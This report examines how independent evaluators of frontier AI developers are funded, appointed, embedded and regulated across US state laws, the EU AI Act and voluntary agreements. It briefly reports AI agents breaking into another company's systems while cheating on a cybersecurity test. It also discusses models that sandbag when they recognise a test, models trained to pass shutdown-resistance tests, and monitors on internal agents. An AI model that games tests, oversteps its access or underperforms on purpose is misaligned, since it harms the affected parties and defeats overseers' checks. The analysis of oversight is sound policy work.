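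The signatories first want evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should take no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Because the restriction covers only "other" business, a developer may still pay for the evaluation itself.

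Developers should also bring in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. An evaluator who softens a finding is hard to catch unless another evaluator has looked at the same evidence and can point out the difference.

On transparency, the letter covers the evaluators' methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. The evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

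The fourth condition is that a company should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing a reasonable method or reaching an unflattering conclusion. Evaluators should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should be secure even after a bad report. Finally, they should have the same access as a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with relevant staff.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and the count later passed 200. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and people who run or work for organisations that might be hired as embedded evaluators, such as Transluce's chief executive. They signed in a personal capacity, but some of their employers would gain if every developer had to embed outsiders. The conditions would also exclude competitors with commercial ties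 to developers, such as large consultancies. That is a reason to look closely at the condition on commercial business, though the condition is sound whoever benefits from it. The letter is not binding, and it does not define "significant".

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing whether they act as intended and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

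Several of the seven questions are easy to answer. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. Tom's Guide, comparing the deal with the letter, pointed out that the two also have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic says Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. To the extent that Accenture builds those services on Claude, it has a user's interest in the model and is not a third party in ISO/IEC's sense.

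On an ordinary reading, the arrangement does not meet the letter's condition on commercial ties. The managers who run the joint group presumably care about its sales, whatever share of Accenture's revenue it brings in, and a report that Claude's safeguards fail would make their product harder to sell. It could be argued that the group is not "significant" to Accenture, which reported revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Accenture's size does protect it in one way, because it could survive losing Anthropic as a customer, which a ten-person evaluator might not.

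Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the consultancy knows how large organisations use AI, but that knowledge comes from the same commercial work that creates the conflict of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic says it is paying directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It is in talks with METR about a trial that METR would fund itself. The agreement with Accenture is not exclusive on either side.

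These reasons justify paying an evaluator now better than they justify choosing one that has a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic could have paid a firm that had no other dealings with it, though such a firm perhaps couldn't have supplied as many people as quickly. If METR or another self-funded group does join, the most useful thing Anthropic could do is give it some of the same questions as Accenture and let both publish their answers.

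Who writes the report and who can redact it are less settled. Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish, but Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not findings just because they are unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that reserves such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His position is stricter than the Forum's letter and probably too strict, because an unredacted report could teach an attacker how to break the safeguards it describes. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, objected more narrowly that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". "Proprietary" could cover almost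 anything a company has written down, so the promise about unfavourable findings would mean little unless someone other than Anthropic ruled on disputed redactions.

Accenture describes its evaluators as working "alongside Anthropic's internal teams", so some of their work may be extra help for the developer rather than verification. Readers of the evaluators' first report can look for a stated claim and a conclusion that Accenture reached on its own.

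### METR and OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They published their findings in August.

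METR appears much more financially independent than Accenture. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, a policy that would cover this job. But OpenAI still decided whether to let the investigators in and for how long. An unpaid agreement also doesn't settle who may edit the text, as METR's arrangement with Anthropic over Opus 5.5 shows.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties might make METR lenient when it assesses Anthropic and harsh when it investigates Anthropic's rival OpenAI, so the general rule that bad news is more believable needs some care when applied to METR's August report on OpenAI. But the evidence for the break-in itself does not depend on METR's word, because OpenAI has acknowledged it and has been notifying other organisations affected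 by its agents.

Staff also move between AI companies and the organizations that check them. Bak-Coleman notes that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his recent job. A former employee knows where to look and which explanations to doubt, but may also have friends at the company or own shares in it. Readers need to know when the researcher left and whether he kept any equity.

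OpenAI signed METR up again in November for two assessments, one of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and one of monitoring. That suggests METR did not lose its access because of the August report. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. There may be ordinary reasons for that, such as security, but a developer that sets the scope of an assessment can reward or punish an evaluator without denying it access.

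### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that Balesni and Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

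Balesni, who gave the most specific account, wrote that someone told him in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned in an open letter that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

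OpenAI denies this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

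An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be true if an employee told an evaluator something that he considered harmless but the company considered confidential. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month, which addressed one of Balesni's worries, but the signing doesn't show whether staff now feel free to speak.

The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, and its fifth gives them candid conversations with staff, but neither protects the staff from retaliation by the company. Before work starts, an evaluator could ask the company to agree to a written list of what employees may discuss with the evaluator, and to promise not to retaliate against anyone for discussing those things.

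Under OpenAI's more cautious November terms with Apollo, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This rule guards against mistaken hearsay and could protect an employee from blame for a published claim. It also gives OpenAI close to a veto over testimony that no document supports. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI declined to attest, and readers should treat that disclosure as a finding.

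### Who should pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that to a degree "the problem, as always, is money". The usual cautionary example comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites this case, along with research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

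Payment by the developer is quick, can grow with the amount of work, and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. If the fee is fixed and paid in advance, it also doesn't depend on the result. But the checker still hopes to be hired again, especially if it is a small firm with one or two large customers.

Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a pooled fund. Each large developer would contribute a share of what it invests in general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05% of capital spending. Leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

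Changing who selects the assessor probably matters more than pooling the money. If a developer pays into a fund but still picks its own assessor, the assessor still has to please the developer. The proposal also has weaknesses. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, help to start the fund, and a board with too many industry members could favour assessors the whole industry is comfortable with. If contributions are voluntary, a company can leave after a bad report. The fund could also appoint an assessor without being able to make the developer grant access.

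Philanthropy avoids the developer's money altogether and has paid for much of the work so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many of the Forum's members to money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have put large sums into reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and argues that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such donors could push an evaluator toward alarming results if they are convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, or toward reassuring results about a developer if they own shares in it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by disclosing its large donors and any holdings they have in AI companies.

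For checks that could stop a release, a fund that selects the assessor seems the best of these arrangements, provided companies cannot withdraw from it at will. No such fund yet exists on any scale. Until one does, using evaluators with different sources of funding is safer than relying on any one source, because a developer's fee and a donor's grant are unlikely to bias two evaluators in the same direction.

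### Shopping for a lenient checker

A developer that can choose its checker can look for a lenient one. The crudest way is to hire several in private and publish only the best result. Suppose each of four checkers would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. A developer that commits to one in advance has a 20% chance of a false pass. Hiring all four and publishing only a pass raises that to about 59% (1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59) if the checkers err independently. Checkers who use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would usually be lower, but still above 20%.

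Even without secrecy, developers can shop for a lenient checker by learning which ones are strict and hiring the others. They can also shop for a narrow assignment. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each of its four assessors, with very different amounts of time and access. The differences may be justified, since the four are doing different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for instance, that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, while METR's assessments centre on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But a company that wanted good headlines could give its toughest assessor the easiest question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies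 than people.

Having more checkers makes it harder for any one company to dominate the field, but it worsens the independence problem by giving developers more choice over who checks them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. A fund that assigns the checker would mostly avoid this trade-off. Without one, developers could announce each engagement before the work starts, as OpenAI did in November, so that people notice if a report never appears. Someone commissioning or buying on the strength of a check can ask for a list of every outside body that examined the same model, including those that stopped early or published nothing. Rotating checkers is less useful if the developer chooses the replacement.

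### Whether evaluators inside a company stay independent

Chiodo objects to embedding mainly because evaluators with a badge and a desk go for Friday drinks with the staff and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Capture here means that checkers gradually adopt the outlook of the organisation they are supposed to check. This can happen without bribes, because evaluators hear a reasonable explanation for each problem from people they like and, after some months, come to think the same way.

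The reply is that outsiders see too little to check much of what matters. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to employees. A tester who receives the finished model for a week can do none of this. Some of the best support for the reply comes from Chiodo himself, who told Krywko that auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given nothing, and that they need "access to people, primarily." Auditors who need to talk to engineers for weeks will get to know them, even if they don't work in the same building.

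Staying outside the company does not protect evaluators' independence much either. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic and the small firm that wants another contract face those pressures whether or not they are embedded. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as already dealing with a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Embedding adds friendship to these pressures, but it also gives evaluators a good deal more evidence. The objection would be decisive only if the friendships distorted more findings than the extra evidence improved, and embedding of this kind is too new for anyone to have measured that.

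Contract terms can reduce some of the risk. Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, which gives them less time to form loyalties than an open-ended posting would, but also less time to learn how the company works. An evaluator could assign staff who never work on site to review the evidence and write the conclusions. It could also bar staff from taking a job with the developer for a year or two after an assessment, though this would deter some recruits. The people on site would still decide which evidence their colleagues see, so at least two organisations should examine the most important questions, and each should be free to publish its disagreements with the other.

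## What laws and agreements require of checkers

Most of the safeguards for independence described so far work only if the developer agrees to them. A law can make them mandatory, but few laws do so yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the laws on the most powerful models in Illinois, California and New York, and finds that only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but developers there still don't have to hire one.

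The table covers the main laws on outside checks, along with the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

| Instrument | Must there be an outside check? | Who may do it? | Who approves the checker? | Against what standard? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Nobody; the developer chooses | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Publication; fines if the finding shows a violation |
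| California SB 813 | No | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Methods that the IVO proposes in its application | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | No | From 2029, only registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | The same agency registers them without endorsing them | Widely recognised industry standards, where they exist | The developer receives the report |
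| Connecticut pilot | No | Up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | Risk levels that the IVO proposes and the department accepts | Corrective action or loss of verification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some | A notified body | A national authority | The Act's requirements | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Nobody; the developer chooses | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | The developer must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable |

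### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI companies to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to a company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later.

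The Act sets conditions for the auditor, but no state body has to approve the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly fail the first condition. It is less clear whether a consultancy with a joint sales business, like Accenture's with Anthropic, would fail it too, because the Act does not define "financial interest".

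The auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime, or a loss of control. The company sets the thresholds itself, so an Illinois audit will resemble the compliance review of Larkspur, the imaginary developer that passed by following a limit it had recently loosened.

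The same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead auditors to check more than procedures. If a company has announced that its model cannot meaningfully help with a major cyberattack, an auditor can hardly judge that statement without evidence about the model. It is uncertain how much evidence auditors will ask for, and the first few may set the precedent.

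The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

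A bad report does not stop a release, but it would usually describe a failure to follow the framework, which is itself a violation. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company only just large enough to be covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report may worry it more than the fine.

Anthropic supported the audit requirement. According to WAND, the company said the plan takes practices that leading developers already follow voluntarily and makes them a baseline for everyone. That description is fair, since the law lets each developer write its own thresholds. It also suggests that the law will have the most effect on companies that currently do little.

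If a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least as strict as the Illinois Act's and meets the Act's other conditions, Illinois can designate it. A company can then comply with it instead, and breaking the federal rules would count as breaking the Illinois Act.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's SB 813 creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and application rules. Applicants will have to show that they are competent and submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants are independent of the companies they would assess, although those companies may pay IVOs at market rates. The agency must also write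 procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

The Act does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer that chooses to do so gets a modest benefit if somebody later sues over harm from the system, because the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

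The bill was originally much stronger. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for meeting California law and one for going substantially beyond it.

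The legislature dropped the certificates, the presumption and the commission. Some summaries are out of date. GovBuddy's page, for example, still describes the commission, although the law's text on the same page does not include one. Removing the presumption gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but it also removes the risk that a lenient certifier would protect a careless developer from lawsuits.

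AB 1405 covers anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers or conducts one from 1 January 2029 must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would fall outside the law unless it formed part of such an audit.

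Registration is more like a directory listing than a licence. The auditor files its contact details, its certifications, the California laws it audits against and the standards it uses. The agency publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor. The conduct rules are stricter. An auditor may not examine its own earlier work for the developer or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a significant role at the developer in the matter under audit.

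Individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have broken this rule if the assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that ban. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's independence rules.

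AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the audit report, and it sets no penalty for a bad finding about the developer. But the report must list matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. A buyer considering a system that has had a covered audit should ask the developer for that part in particular. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

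California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. The group had not reported by early October 2026, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* gave November as its deadline. SB 813 and AB 1405 are the rules to plan around unless the legislature acts on the group's recommendations.

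### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates the Connecticut act to 27 May 2026. The section on IVOs takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the pilot ends on 30 June 2030. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs, and participation is voluntary for developers.

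The act requires each applicant to name the risks it will check for and propose what level of each is acceptable, how to measure it and what target to use. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant and signs an agreement that fixes the scope and the minimum standards. Fathom describes the pilot differently, as one in which the state sets the safety outcomes. Having applicants propose the standards lets the department draw on expertise it probably lacks. But applicants want developers as customers, so the rigour of the standards depends a good deal on whether the department challenges their initial definition of "safe enough".

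An IVO that finds a problem can require corrective action, or suspend or revoke its verification. It must also reassess a model after a material change, including a change in how people use it. A developer that starts offering a verified coding agent to hospitals might therefore need a new check even if the model hasn't changed.

In return, the developer may use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, if the verification covered the risk at issue. It cannot do so in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency, or if it misled the IVO, behaved recklessly or ignored a required correction. The state can withdraw its approval of the IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and that harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

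The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, so it will have at most about eighteen months of experience to draw on. Virginia has gone less far, ordering a formal study of the IVO model in April 2026, according to Fathom. The study does not require any developer to be checked.

### Which systems need a notified body in the European Union

Press accounts sometimes give the impression that all high-risk AI in the EU needs independent approval. Under Articles 6 and 43 of the EU's AI Act, most of the uses on the high-risk list do not. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, comes in only for certain systems:

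- **Biometric systems.** These identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. The provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications. If it has, it may choose to assess itself.
- **The other high-risk uses in Annex III.** These include certain systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and other essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. The provider assesses its own system, with no notified body.
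- **AI in regulated products.** If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as a lift, the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Cars and aircraft follow their own sector's rules.

A bank's credit-scoring tool is therefore high-risk, but its provider can declare that it conforms without an outsider ever looking at it.

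None of these duties has started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties for Annex III uses, including biometrics, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

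The provider chooses and pays its notified body, much as a developer in Illinois chooses its auditor. But the body must first satisfy a national authority, and it must be independent of both the provider and the provider's competitors. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market-surveillance authority replaces the notified body. If a notified body finds that a system fails the requirements, it refuses the certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market. Auditors under the American state laws have no comparable power.

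### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The model behind a chatbot or coding agent is usually a general-purpose model, which the AI Act treats separately. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, but the Act does not require outside evaluators.

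Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, technical skill and good information security, but no government approves them.

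Two exceptions weaken this commitment. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it rewards a company for not searching hard. An outsider judging a signatory should therefore ask when the search began and whom the company approached.

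The company judges the evaluators' findings against its own criteria for acceptable risk. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

### Proposals in Congress, and the companies' positions

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft from June 2026, circulated for comment and not legally binding. Under the draft, federally licensed IVOs would oversee frontier models continuously. An IVO that found an imminent threat or a model out of compliance would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states. They could then ask a court for penalties or for an injunction, which could halt a deployment.

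The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would add testing requirements to federal law, was still a proposal in early October. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Jay Obernolte, a co-author of the June draft, supports the bill, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published positions around the same time as the June draft. Fathom, which ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names as SB 813's sponsor, summarizes both. In its account, the companies agree that someone other than the developer should do the testing, but disagree about who appoints the tester and what government can do with a bad result. Anthropic wants licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. It would let government block or deter deployment of a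 model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. OpenAI would let each developer retain its own auditor and would give government an advisory role.

The evidence on how evaluators should be appointed favours Anthropic's position. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Neither a licence nor a pooled fund would remove that pressure if the developer still chose the evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

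The arguments are more evenly balanced on whether government should be able to block a release. A fine comes after the harm, and if a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. But evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and an agency with a veto could use it for political reasons or delay useful products by deciding slowly. Under the discussion draft, a judge would decide. That protects the developer against a poor finding, but it works only if the IVO sees the model early enough for a court to act, and courts will need help to assess the evidence. A power to pause a release briefly while a court considers the matter seems worthwhile for catastrophic risks, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary faults, which a developer can usually correct after release.

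People also disagree about whether checks should be compulsory. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right, because a legal duty mainly raises the standard at the companies that would otherwise do least, while the quality of work beyond that minimum depends on things that are hard to require by law.

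### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development", reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no court could use it to make a signatory appoint an auditor, though a company that never appointed one would be breaking a public promise.

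Finland's foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework will be easy to build before the United States has a domestic one.

### An example: a coding agent released in 2028

Suppose Larkspur's revenue grew to $600 million in 2027 and it trained its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In March 2028, it releases a coding agent built on that model in the United States and the EU.

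Illinois requires the most of Larkspur. The company must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state, a published safety framework, and a transparency report for the new model. It must also hire an auditor that year. The auditor would check, for example, whether Larkspur ran the hacking tests its framework promises and applied its own limit to the result. The Act requires the audit yearly, not with each release, so customers could be using the agent for months before anyone outside the company sees the records.

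High revenue alone would not bring Larkspur under the audit duty. If it had only built a harness around another company's model, it would not have trained a frontier model, and any audit duty would fall on the other company. If it had retrained that model extensively, it would be less clear whether Larkspur had the duty. The Act counts the original training run together with later modifications, but it does not specify how this applies when two companies share the work.

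In California, Larkspur has to publish a safety framework under the state's existing frontier law, but the law doesn't require an outside check. Larkspur could hire an IVO if the agency has designated any by then. It could also hire an unregistered auditor, because the registration rule does not begin until 2029. In Connecticut, it could volunteer for the pilot and show that its model meets the target levels for harms such as damage to customers' property. Virginia's study places no requirements on Larkspur.

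A general coding agent is not on the EU's high-risk list, so Larkspur needs no notified body for it. If Larkspur sold a version that ranks job applicants by their answers to programming tests, that version would be a high-risk employment system, and Larkspur itself would have to assess it. A version used as a safety component in a lift would need a third-party assessment if Larkspur put it on the market after 2 August 2028.

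Larkspur has to evaluate the underlying model whatever the agent is for, because the model is at twenty times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. If Larkspur has signed the Code of Practice, it must normally bring in outside evaluators too. It did not sign the White House accord, and the federal proposals would affect it only if Congress had passed one of them by then.

Now suppose the agent turns out to be very good at hacking but stays just under the high limit in Larkspur's framework. The Illinois auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance. An IVO in Connecticut could refuse to verify the same model if cyberattacks were among the risks the IVO covered, but Larkspur would not have to apply for verification. The European Commission could demand changes or restrict the model in the EU if it learned of the problem and judged the risk serious enough.

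## Deciding how much the checker must see

The European Commission can examine Larkspur's model on its own authority, but most checkers see only what a contract lets them see. Whoever negotiates that contract should start from the claim being checked. A checker needs little more than an account and some time to find out how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. To find out whether a company's training taught its model to cheat, the checker needs the training records and probably some conversations with the people who ran the training.

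### The ladder of access

Each further kind of access lets a checker test more claims about Larkspur's coding agent. With an ordinary customer's account, a checker can test the claim that the agent refuses a plain request to write ransomware. But that account is a poor way to check Larkspur's score of 54% on its 50 hacking tasks, because the product comes with its own harness and Larkspur can change the model behind it without telling anyone.

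A programming interface (API) lets the checker choose the model version, supply a harness and send thousands of requests automatically, which is enough to rerun the hacking tasks and check the score. But some of the 23 failures may have been refusals, so the rerun wouldn't show how well the model would do for an attacker who had got around them. An API also exposes the checker's questions, which pass through the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, such as unpublished test questions, and argue that access arrangements have to protect both sides.

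To measure what the attacker could get, the checker needs a version of the model without safeguards, like the one OpenAI's biology specialists used. The checker can then test the claim that even a fully cooperative model stays under Larkspur's limit of 60%. The score alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might have found a shortcut, or recognised the test and held back.

A checker who reads the agent's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, can examine the claim that the agent solved the tasks in the intended way and look for passages where it planned to cheat. But the traces may be incomplete, and they don't show what the developer rewarded during training.

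John Steidley of the research group Palisade says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that an outsider needs training data and evaluation logs to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. Without them, a good score could reflect either good behaviour or training for the test. A checker who also has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can retrain it as an attacker would or study its internal workings. Neither the weights nor the training data and logs show how the company's engineers use the model in-house.

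At the highest level of access, the checker interviews staff and examines internal deployments, meaning the company's own uses of its models. Suppose Larkspur claims that its engineers never run an unreleased agent without a monitor. The checker can compare the logs with what the engineers say. But the checker cannot verify that Larkspur has hidden nothing, because a company determined to deceive could leave a system off the list it gives the checker or tell its staff what to say.

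Contracts don't have to follow this order. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research a high level of access, covering training data and intermediate versions of models, but will let it talk only to authorised employees.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less on trust, and at AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

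How much access an auditor should get depends on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it is meant to provide. Access can include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

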